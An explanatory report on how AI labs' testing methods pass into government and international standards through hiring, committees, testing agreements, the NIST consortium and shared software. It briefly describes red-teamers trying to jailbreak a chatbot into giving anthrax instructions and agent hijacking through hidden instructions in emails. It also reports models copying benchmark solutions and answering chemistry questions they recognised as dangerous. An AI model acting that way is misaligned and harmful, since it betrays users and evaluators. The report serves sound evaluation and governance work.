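# How AI labs' methods for testing models reach government standards, and what limits this

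## Who sets standards for testing AI, and what do AI labs know that they need?

A standard for testing AI is a published document with instructions for measuring what an AI model can do or tends to do. Government agencies and international committees write these documents, and their legal force varies widely. Much of the practice behind them began inside AI labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable ("frontier") models. Public authorities in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom now want methods that any competent test body, public or private, could apply to a model it did not build. The knowledge they need to develop these methods is held largely by the firms whose products they want to test.

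### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured attempt to measure what an AI model can do or tends to do. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, for example, each task comes from the history of a real software project. The model receives the project's code and a description of a feature to add, and writes the change. A program then runs tests, and the model passes if the new feature works and the change hasn't broken anything that worked before. The score is the share of tasks passed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that frontier models' scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

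An uplift study compares people's performance with and without AI help, whereas a benchmark tests only the model. Uplift studies therefore come closer to measuring what governments worry about, which is whether a model makes a dangerous person more capable. The British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), made existing tools such as internet search the point of comparison. In January 2024, OpenAI published a small uplift study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It randomly assigned 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to work with the internet alone or with the internet and GPT-4. Participants answered questions on the steps of making a biological threat, and graders scored their answers out of ten. Accuracy with GPT-4 was 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 points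 higher among the students, but these differences were too small to distinguish from chance with so few participants.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide government specialists wrote for outside testers, distinguishes automated benchmarks from red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weak points), agentic evaluations (long tasks that the model carries out with tools) and propensity evaluations (measures of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way). All these tests raise the problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. For example, a multiple-choice test on virology may show that a model remembers textbooks but reveal little about whether it could help anyone in a laboratory.

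### What the labs know

Staff at AI labs can test a model before its release, with the safeguards switched off, and can ask the colleagues who trained it why it behaves as it does. Outsiders need the lab's permission for this kind of access. CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre, examines unreleased models because leading companies agree to it, an arrangement that NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes as voluntary.

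A model's test scores can fall for reasons unrelated to its abilities, such as when one provider lets it read less text at a time than another does, or rounds its numbers to save computing power. A lab's engineers can look up these server settings, but outside testers mostly have to guess them. The Network advises outside testers to check early results against the developer's reported scores or other published evaluations and to investigate large gaps, though for a brand-new model the developer's scores may be the only ones available.

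Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to find the best performance a model can give. A tester might reword the instructions, give the model a command line, or have it produce several answers and keep the best. Much of the work goes into the harness, the software that supplies the model with tools, memory and instructions during a test. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites gains from elicitation comparable to those from five to twenty times more training compute. A tester who elicits badly can therefore declare a model harmless when a skilled user would find dangerous capabilities. The paper calls the work "part science, part craft" and reports that current methods transfer poorly from one model or task to another, which makes them hard to write down as a procedure.

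Testers can also take elicitation too far. If they refine prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, they will overstate what the model can do. The Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes, and suggests dividing the questions: two to five for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the end. Government testers have this kind of knowledge too. UK AISI spent two months standardising elicitation across its teams and then published its checklist.

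This testing takes computing infrastructure. Testers need to repeat each task several times, because a model's answers vary from run to run, and they need to store full records of what the model did. Long tasks with tools make testing much more expensive. The Network acknowledges that outside testers will often be short of resources, but it leaves open which steps they should prioritise and whether a cheaper version of an evaluation still counts as good practice. A lab that owns or rents large data centres has less need to make these trade-offs.

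The least visible part of AI labs' expertise is their experience of tests that went wrong. OpenAI has given an unusually full account of its experience with coding benchmarks. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the original SWE-bench asked models to fix real faults reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI released a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company was giving up that version because of growing contamination (models had met test material in training), and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

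OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and identified 200 as broken. Experienced software engineers, five to a task, identified 249. Some tests rejected correct solutions for lacking details that the instructions never mentioned, while others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The estimate may be low, since reviewers closely examined only the flagged tasks. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that passed 80.3% must have passed some broken ones.

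Outsiders can catch such faults. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding models copying solutions from the projects' change records, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Guidance, standards and codes of practice

People use "standard" loosely for almost any official document about testing. This section distinguishes four kinds, because a lab can ignore some of them without legal penalty.

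| Document | Who approves it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The government body that issues it, without a committee's formal consensus | None of its own |
| Formal standard | The members of a recognised standards organisation, by a consensus procedure | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
| Harmonised standard | A European standards organisation, at the European Commission's request; the Commission then cites it in the EU's Official Journal | Voluntary, but gives a presumption of conformity with the EU law it covers |
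| Code of practice under the EU AI Act | Independent experts draft it; the Commission and a board of member states assess whether it is adequate | Voluntary; signatories can rely on it to show compliance, without a presumption of conformity |

A presumption of conformity is worth money to a company. If the company follows the harmonised standard, authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company that takes another route must show that it complies.

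NIST AI 800-2, a US document on automated benchmark evaluations, is guidance. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a formal standard, but it covers how an organisation manages AI and contains no procedure for testing a model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. The Network notes that its third appendix requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (results agree when different bodies run the same test). Testers still need a method for meeting these requirements.

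### The bodies

**NIST**, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce. It does not regulate AI companies. *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that NIST revised in September 2026, describes the agency's AI work as ranging from research and testing to guidelines and standards.

**CAISSI** is NIST's AI testing centre, and it has had three names. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), a notice from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recorded the change the next day. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super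 intelligence", as Space.com reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. By the following day, the centre's recruitment page used its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The latest change barely altered the centre's tasks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats almost line for line the list in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, issued for the 2025 renaming, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISSI is to be industry's main government contact for testing, evaluate capabilities that bear on national security, develop guidelines, and help industry write voluntary standards. It must also resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and secure US dominance of international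 standards, so its staff bring a national interest as well as a technical one to the international committees.

**ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42**, created in 2017, is the international committee for AI standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run it jointly, and its members are national standards bodies.

**CEN-CENELEC JTC 21** is its European counterpart, which two European standards organisations set up in 2021. Its main job is to write the harmonised standards that the Commission has requested for the AI Act.

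**The EU AI Office** is a department of the European Commission. It supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act and organised the drafting of the code of practice. Through the Office, the Commission can evaluate a model itself and fine the developer. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has these powers.

**UK AISI**, the AI Security Institute, is part of the British government's science and technology department. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* says the government set it up to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". It began work in November 2023. Its own early account of its methods lists tests of four large language models from major companies, several pre-deployment tests, and an open-source framework for running evaluations.

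**The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science** brings together the testing bodies of nine countries and the European Union. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It publishes guidance but does not vote on formal standards. According to the AI Security Institute, members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue their work on best practice.

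### From proposal to formal standard

Each country votes in ISO and IEC through a single national body, such as the British Standards Institution or the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Companies cannot vote, but they work with academics and others to settle their country's position on a domestic committee run by the national body.

Work usually begins when a national body proposes a new standard. The proposal needs a two-thirds majority in a vote of the committee's participating members, and a handful of countries willing to supply experts. The project then goes to a working group. National bodies nominate its experts, who are supposed to speak from their own knowledge and not for their country or employer, though the employer generally pays for their time. They write a working draft and revise it, often for a year or more. An AI lab's scientist has the best chance of getting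 a method into the text at this stage, when a few people with detailed knowledge are choosing the words.

When the working group is satisfied, the draft goes to the committee's national bodies for comment, and the experts have to answer each comment. The goal is consensus, which in ISO's rules doesn't require unanimity but means that no important party still opposes the draft on a matter of substance. A fuller draft then goes to every ISO and IEC member for a twelve-week ballot. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If the text needs technical changes after that, members vote once more, yes or no, on a final draft.

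JTC 21 follows a similar process, with a public enquiry and a vote that takes account of each country's population. National bodies must then adopt the European standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. The Commission checks a harmonised standard against the law before citing it in the Official Journal. Until the standard is cited, complying with it gives no presumption of conformity.

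An ISO standard commonly takes about three years from proposal to publication, and JTC 21 has already missed the dates the Commission first set. SWE-bench Pro went from hard to nearly saturated in eight months, so a committee that had put it in a draft would have had to remove it before the first ballot on the finished text closed. To last longer, a standard would have to describe how to choose and check a benchmark, and let the tester decide which one to use.

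### Why the United States leaves this to private bodies

American law has favoured private standards for three decades. Under the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, federal agencies must use standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of government-made ones, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. ANSI, which represents the United States in ISO, is a private non-profit organisation. The reasons for this approach apply to other industries as well as AI. Companies know their products and pay for the experts, the government saves the cost of writing its own rules, and firms more readily follow standards they helped to write. Shared standards also make exporting easier.

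In his June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump attributed American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". CAISI accordingly relies on voluntary agreements, and no lab has to follow its guidance.

Voluntary standards work well when customers bear the harm of a bad product, because they then insist on the standard. That pressure is weaker for the risks CAISI tests for. If a model helped someone attack a hospital's computers, most of the victims would not be people who had bought access to the model. This is the best argument for putting some legal force behind a test, and the EU has partly accepted it. But EU legislators set the requirement and leave the technical detail to CEN and CENELEC, which are also private associations. Both systems therefore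 depend on people from industry to write the standards.

### Participation, uptake and adoption

It is much easier to show that AI labs send people to meetings than that the meetings changed anything, so it helps to separate three levels of evidence. Participation means that people from the labs take part, which a membership list or workshop programme can prove. Uptake means that a lab's method appears in a published text. Adoption means that others use the text, for instance when a test body follows it in a real test or a government buyer writes it into a contract.

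More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere attended NIST's workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Working groups often reject proposals, so attendance doesn't show whether anything a particular company's staff said ended up in NIST's guidance. Written comments on a draft don't show this either, unless the agency publishes its replies.

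A resemblance between a lab's paper and an official text doesn't prove that the method came from the lab. For example, keeping the questions used for tuning separate from those used for the final test is ordinary practice in machine learning, and a government author could have learned it at university, from UK AISI's checklist or from a lab. Showing that the method came from a lab requires a citation, a comment record or a feature of the method too unusual to have come from elsewhere.

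The step from uptake to adoption can also fail, because publishing a document does not oblige anyone to use it. At least one other group of officials, the Network, has drawn on NIST AI 800-2 to write its own guide. Only test reports could show whether any test body has run an evaluation following either document.

AI labs can also adopt a test without a committee, a ballot or national standards bodies. After OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, it became a regular feature of model announcements. It remained one for about eighteen months, until OpenAI concluded that it no longer measured what it was meant to measure.

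## How do lab scientists and their methods reach standards bodies?

A government can learn how AI labs test their models most quickly by hiring someone who has done it. Companies can also share their methods more slowly by sending experts to standards committees, letting officials test unreleased models, joining a research consortium that NIST runs, or working through industry associations and shared software. A scientist who changes jobs brings unwritten judgement that a committee can't use until its members put it into words. Some of these routes leave much less of a public record than others, which limits what outsiders can find out about whose methods went where.

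### Hiring

In April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as Head of AI Safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. At OpenAI, Christiano had run the language model alignment team and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and started a project to test frontier models independently of their developers. That project became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), now one of the best-known outside testers. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, his job at the institute was to design and run tests for capabilities that matter to national security, and to contribute guidance on how to conduct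 such tests. He still held the post in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, more than a year before the company released ChatGPT. He probably learned more about testing dangerous capabilities at the non-profit than at OpenAI. His career is good evidence that people move from labs to government, but weaker evidence that he brought a lab's current test methods with him.

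UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from a lab more recently. He led Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, whose work included the safety of large language models. Before that he led a team at OpenAI, according to *Geoffrey Irving*, a biography from the non-profit AI research organisation LawZero. In June 2026, UK AISI still listed him as chief scientist and Chris Summerfield as a research director. Between them, they have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

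Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also came from OpenAI, but she led its governance team, which worked on policy. That experience is more likely to help the institute negotiate with labs and choose which risks to examine than write a better test harness. Leung also advises the prime minister on AI, so she can pass on what the testers learn. The institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

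The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, described some of the work these people oversee. On a Tuesday in May, four of the institute's experts tried to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax. They asked for the ingredients in several ways, and when the model refused, they used an algorithm of their own. Skill at this comes mostly from practice. An experienced tester can often judge whether another hour's work would break a refusal, and a new colleague can learn to do the same by working beside them.

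Hiring scientists from labs can bring a standards body more unwritten knowledge than any other route, but that knowledge goes out of date quickly. Labs change their models, tools and tests every few months, and a scientist who has left no longer sees the new ones. Former employees are also usually bound by confidentiality, so they can use their general skills but can't share private test questions. The public record of these hires consists mainly of press releases and short biographies, which show where someone worked but almost never which techniques they brought with them.

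People also move from government to labs. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, left the government in early 2025 and joined Anthropic, where she took charge of work on socially beneficial uses of AI. Her background is in law and economic policy, so she probably brought more knowledge of how officials think about testing than of test methods. Political control of appointments is another obstacle for lab scientists moving into government. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the US centre.

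### Seats on standards committees

An American company that wants a say in SC 42, the international AI committee, starts with the AI group of the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), an ANSI-accredited standards developer. The group settles the American position on SC 42's drafts. According to INCITS's *Where IT all begins*, any organisation or individual can join by signing an agreement and paying the fees, and a small firm has the same vote as a large one. Members can then put forward experts for SC 42's working groups. A German company would go through the German Institute for Standardization (DIN), and a French one through AFNOR. Both bodies also send experts to JTC 21, the European committee.

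The fee is unlikely to deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the work also takes years of an expert's time. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reports that civil-society groups, small firms and many delegations from poorer countries lack the money and time to take part, while large technology companies have staff who attend constantly. Even at a rich lab, the scientists who know most about testing are also needed elsewhere, since every new model needs testing before release.

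Large technology companies use this route. In May 2024, the officers listed on INCITS's *AI* page included Lenora Zimmerman of Google, a vice chair, and John Calhoon of Microsoft, an international representative. In April 2024, the participants listed on INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* page included Amazon Web Services, Apple, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA, as well as NIST and the National Security Agency. The page also listed the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

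No readily available public record names an employee of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind as an expert in SC 42, but some may still take part. The list of participants also left out Google, even though a Google employee was vice chair, so it was probably incomplete. It is also more than two years old, and OpenAI or Anthropic could have joined since. ISO requires an account to see SC 42's working documents, and INCITS restricts access to its AI group's annual report. JTC 21 draws its experts from European national bodies, so the American lists don't cover them, and it is unknown whether any of the three labs takes part there.

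This secrecy is a choice. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes standards, publishes the names and employers of its *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee* members on the committee's page. The list shows that Alibaba, Huawei and China Telecommunications Corporation have people on the committee. If SC 42 did the same for its working groups, anyone could check within minutes whether the labs attend.

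It would be harder to find out whether attendees know how to test a frontier model, because the American lists give employers but not job titles. Large companies often send standards specialists, who know the committee's rules and can follow several projects at once. They can bring in a method that a colleague has explained, but will struggle to defend it when another expert asks why the tester should run each task ten times rather than three. A Google employee's presence also doesn't prove that Google DeepMind's evaluation scientists contributed, because Google has many other reasons to care about AI standards.

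AI labs send people to discuss standards when they need a shared standard. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI joined officials from the White House and the Commerce Department on a panel, according to Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They discussed protocols that let AI agents from different companies work together, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol. A company gains little from such a protocol until others use it too, but it can use an internal test on its own, so it has less reason to take the test through a standards committee.

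### Testing agreements

Under a testing agreement, a lab keeps its scientists and gives officials access to its models. The US institute signed its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 (EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a secondary source, gives the same date). On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

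A slide presentation from NIST (2026) describes what officials get from these memoranda of understanding. They can examine models before and after release. They share results with the company in confidence so that it can improve its safeguards and the two sides can develop evaluation methods. The company also waives its terms of service, which normally forbid users to "jailbreak" a model, or trick it into breaking its own rules. Without that waiver, government testers could breach the contract by doing their job properly.

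Developers often supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If a normal model refuses to answer a question about nerve agents, the tester learns that the safeguard worked but not whether the model knew the answer. Without the safeguards, the tester can measure that knowledge directly. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use questions too dangerous to show the company.

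Specialists from elsewhere in government can take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force, which CAISI chairs. In March 2026 its members included the departments of Energy, War and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. A weapons chemist at one of these agencies knows things about the threat that a lab's evaluation team doesn't, so the labs also learn from government.

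NIST reported in May 2026 that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The agreements therefore do lead to testing, but NIST didn't break the total down by company or subject. A model tested for cyber, chemical and biological risks might count as one evaluation or three. The total reflects earlier arrangements, because NIST gave it on the day it announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

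Access to a model also doesn't automatically include access to the lab's methods for testing it. Officials could run their own tests on an OpenAI model for years without learning how OpenAI elicits the model's best performance. The memoranda at least allow officials and labs to discuss such methods, because developing methods is one of the agreements' stated purposes. Working scientists on both sides have these discussions while looking at the same model in the same week, so this route is the best placed to carry up-to-date knowledge.

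Very little of that exchange is open to the public. In May 2026 the Commerce Department took down part of its website describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, as Transformer reported. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre in November as having stopped publishing its research. Some findings appear in the "system card" that labs publish with each major model to describe its tests and risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had found, but none from the American centre. The centre may have found less, or the companies and the government may have agreed to keep its findings private.

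### The NIST consortium

Testing agreements involve one company at a time, but NIST also runs a consortium that includes the labs, universities, banks, software firms and campaign groups. NIST announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and more than 280 organisations joined. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, widened its purpose to include innovation and the use of American AI, and invited new members. By October, after the president's order on "super intelligence", it appeared as the NIST SI Consortium in some official material, though the membership page kept the May name.

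That page, which NIST updated on 20 October 2026, lists about 190 organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (as SpaceXAI) are members. Members also include independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and firms that have tested ordinary products for decades, such as Intertek. In March NIST counted more than 290 members. NIST required existing members to sign an amended agreement, and some may not have done so yet, so the fall may not reflect a loss of interest.

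Members work in task groups. NIST announced six in May 2026:

- one to help draft a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation
- one on annotation, to support NIST's programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI
- one to identify gaps in methods of evaluation and measurement
- one on the weaknesses of language models in intelligence analysis, run with IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder
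- one to write templates for documenting AI models, data and tests
- one on chemical and biological security, revived from the original consortium.

The group on testing has the clearest path to a formal standard. It contributes to NIST's "zero drafts", texts that NIST prepares with outside help and then submits to a private standards organisation. The committee there can still change everything, but editing a complete draft is much easier than starting from nothing, so early contributors can influence the structure and definitions before the committee's experts have met. By March 2026 NIST had published outlines of two zero drafts, one on testing and one on documentation, and planned to release full texts next.

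The later Task Group 8 offers the best evidence that members have had a chance to affect a government text. The group deals with the capabilities, monitoring and containment of AI agents, and NIST intended it for organisations that build and evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Few organisations outside the AI labs build such agents. In October 2026 NIST and two security agencies published guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models, and members of Task Group 8 gave feedback on it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The consortium had not expected to resume work in earnest until August, so the members probably had a few weeks to comment, or a couple of months at most.

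The public record does not show which companies commented, what they asked for or whether NIST changed the text in response. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, each organisation must name every person who contributes, even informally, in its agreement with the agency, but the public list contains only organisations. Members can describe their involvement in public only with a short statement that NIST has written, and must send opinion articles to the agency for clearance, so a lab scientist who had persuaded NIST to adopt a better test could not freely announce it.

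Such rules have a reasonable purpose, which is to stop companies from advertising membership as a government endorsement of their products, and the prescribed statement denies any endorsement. But NIST could ban such advertising and still let members describe their technical contributions, and it could publish those itself.

### How Scale AI and the government built DualChem

Consortium members sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal agency and an outside organisation do research together. The agency can contribute staff and equipment but can't pay its partner. CAISI also signs CRADAs with individual organisations, including METR, the RAND Corporation and Carnegie Mellon University. According to NIST, these agreements give officials access to private benchmarks and let them share versions they have improved.

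DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, is one of the few cases where a method can be followed from the first agreement to a finished product. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, developed it with CAISSI. Scale AI supplies labs with material for training and testing models, so it knows a good deal about how they work. But it doesn't develop frontier models itself, so DualChem isn't an example of a lab handing its own tests to the government.

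Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the idea came out of conversations between Scale and the US institute soon after the institute opened (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). The two announced their agreement in February 2025. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Officials and government specialists then advised on the benchmark's scope and on how to divide the subject into types of question, while Scale contributed its experience of building tests.

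DualChem contains 600 questions written by chemists, most of them with advanced degrees, and checked by reviewers with doctorate-level expertise. The questions cover areas such as designing molecules, synthesising them and purifying the result. An honest researcher and a would-be poisoner might word these requests in exactly the same way, whereas older safety tests often ask for something openly harmful, which a model can learn to spot and refuse. The questions were kept private so that models could not be trained on them.

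Scale published the results on 28 October 2026, twenty months after the agreement. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reported that the company had tested more than 30 models, which averaged about 50% accuracy, and that the best reached about 67%. The models often recognised that a question had a dangerous use and answered it anyway. Their ratings of how dangerous each question was agreed only weakly with those of human experts.

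The project included a small version of an uplift study. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without a language model and about 48% with one. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, said the aim was to measure how much a novice could gain, but someone with a chemistry degree is a novice only compared with a specialist. The score with a model is also close to the models' average on their own, so the participants may mostly have passed on what the model told them. That would still matter for security, but it would make the human part of the experiment less informative. Like a written test on virology, the questions can't show whether anyone would succeed in a laboratory.

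More is public about DualChem than about any other joint project between the centre and a company, including its start date, the partners' roles and the main results. But nearly all of this information comes from Scale, which would like to sell more such work. Fenkell called the project a possible "blueprint" and offered to repeat it for any subject the government cares about.

Keeping DualChem's questions secret protects the test from contamination but makes it harder to use as a standard, because a test body in Germany or Japan can't run it unless someone provides the data. One solution is for a trusted body to hold the questions and run every model on them. NIST launched a programme of roughly this kind in July 2026, which tests models on sequestered data. DualChem is evidence of cooperation but not yet of adoption, since neither Scale's account nor FedScoop's reports that CAISSI has used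 it to assess a model.

### Industry groups

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit funded by the largest American AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its staff bring together specialists from these companies and publish reports on what the specialists agree on. A government agency that consults the Forum hears from several labs at once, and each lab can discuss its practice without being named as the source of every detail.

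The disadvantage is that agreement among competitors tends to remove the most specific material. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) reported that the Forum's members were developing standardised methods for assessing capabilities. It left open how to set a baseline for comparison and suggested that companies might benefit from a common approach. The report shows that the labs share a problem, but not what any one of them currently does about it or how well that works.

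The Frontier Model Forum has followed companies' safety frameworks much of the way from lab practice to standard. In late 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework. Each described how the company would test for dangerous capabilities and what it would do if it found them. METR published an introduction to such policies at about the same time. The Forum says more than a dozen companies have since written their own, after signing commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It then published a series of reports on what these frameworks should contain.

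ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (June 2026) invited people to join a new INCITS project to develop a framework for managing the unique risks of frontier AI. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, endorsed the project in the announcement. ANSI also chose him to moderate a session on the subject at its July conference, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. INCITS also settles the American position for SC 42, so a successful text could easily reach that international committee. But the project, like ISO/IEC 42001, is about management, so the framework may not include a procedure for measuring whether a model can help make a weapon.

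The Forum also belongs to the NIST consortium and has sent written comments on NIST drafts. In Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), a response to the testing zero draft, it said it was drawing on its member firms' technical expertise. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800 1* (2024) responded to draft guidance about the misuse of AI models. The Forum's letters and reports are easy to find, but they give the members' shared view and don't show which company supplied an idea or which one objected.

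MLCommons, another member of the consortium, brings companies and universities together to build benchmarks. It became known for MLPerf, a set of tests that chip makers use to compare how fast their products run AI software. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, which measures how chatbots respond to hazardous requests in twelve categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. AILuminate is closer to a test method than the Forum's published advice is, because companies can run it and MLCommons keeps some of the prompts hidden so that developers can't train on them. However, it mainly measures whether a chatbot answers ordinary users safely, and gives little information about the rare, specialised abilities that most concern CAISI and UK AISI.

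### Shared software

Software can specify a testing method more exactly than a document can. A written procedure might require the tester to give the model "appropriate tools", and two readers will choose different ones. A program contains the tools, instructions and scoring rule, so everyone who runs it uses the same ones.

UK AISI applied this idea in Inspect, its open-source evaluation framework, released in May 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts. A dataset contains the tasks and, where they exist, the correct answers. A "solver" controls how the model attempts each task, including its prompt, tools and number of attempts. A "scorer" then marks the result. Most of the skill in capability elicitation goes into the solver. Because it is separate from the tasks, a tester can try a better way of prompting without changing the tasks, and a colleague can see exactly what changed. Inspect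 also saves a log of each run, so a second team can check where a model failed.

A lab that uses Inspect adopts government officials' decisions about how to organise a test, and can exchange tests with them without rewriting the code. Methods also move from labs to government. The public collection of tests for Inspect includes versions of several that Google DeepMind developed to look for dangerous capabilities, so government testers can now run them. Officials have also paid for outside contributions. In November 2024 the AI Security Institute offered a bounty for new evaluations and for agent scaffolds, which are harnesses for long tasks.

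The American centre has also shared code. It studied agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document take control of an AI agent. For this work, it built an imitation of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files written by language models. It published its early results and an improved version of the testing code in January 2025.

Two teams that share code can still get different scores on the same Inspect test because their providers' server settings differ, or because the model has changed since the first run. The code also takes a programmer to read. A standards committee could refer to software, but its members would have to decide which version to approve and what to do when its developers update it.

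It is far easier, though, to trace where a method came from through code than through the other routes, because the public history of an open-source project records each change, its date and the account that made it. The committees, consortium groups and testing agreements offer no record this detailed.

| Route | Known users | What it can carry | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Christiano at CAISSI; Irving and Leung at UK AISI; Kelly from government to Anthropic | Unwritten skill and judgement, which date quickly | Names, posts and careers; almost nothing on particular methods |
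| Committee seats | Google and Microsoft in the American AI group; no readily available record of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind staff in SC 42 | Wording, definitions and written procedures | Some officers and member organisations; working documents closed |
| Testing agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI with CAISSI | Current knowledge of unreleased models, including models without safeguards | Announcements, a total of "more than 40" evaluations, and some findings in labs' system cards |
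| NIST consortium | About 190 organisations, including the main American labs | Comments on drafts; early text for standards | Organisations and task groups; no individuals or contributions |
| Separate research agreements | Scale AI, METR, RAND and others with CAISSI | Complete benchmarks and private data | Varies; fairly full for DualChem, mostly from Scale |
| Industry groups | Frontier Model Forum; MLCommons | Practices that companies agree on; shared benchmarks | Reports, comment letters and benchmark results; individual firms' contributions hard to separate |
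| Shared software | UK AISI's Inspect; CAISSI's agent-hijacking code | Exact tasks, harnesses and scoring rules, in both directions | Public code and a dated history of changes |

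## What separates a research evaluation from a standardised test method?

Two test bodies can run the same code on the same model and still report different scores. Researchers can tolerate this, because they are usually trying to learn about the model and can argue about the details later. It is a bigger problem for a government that restricts any model above a certain score, because the developer will ask why it should trust the body that reported the higher score.

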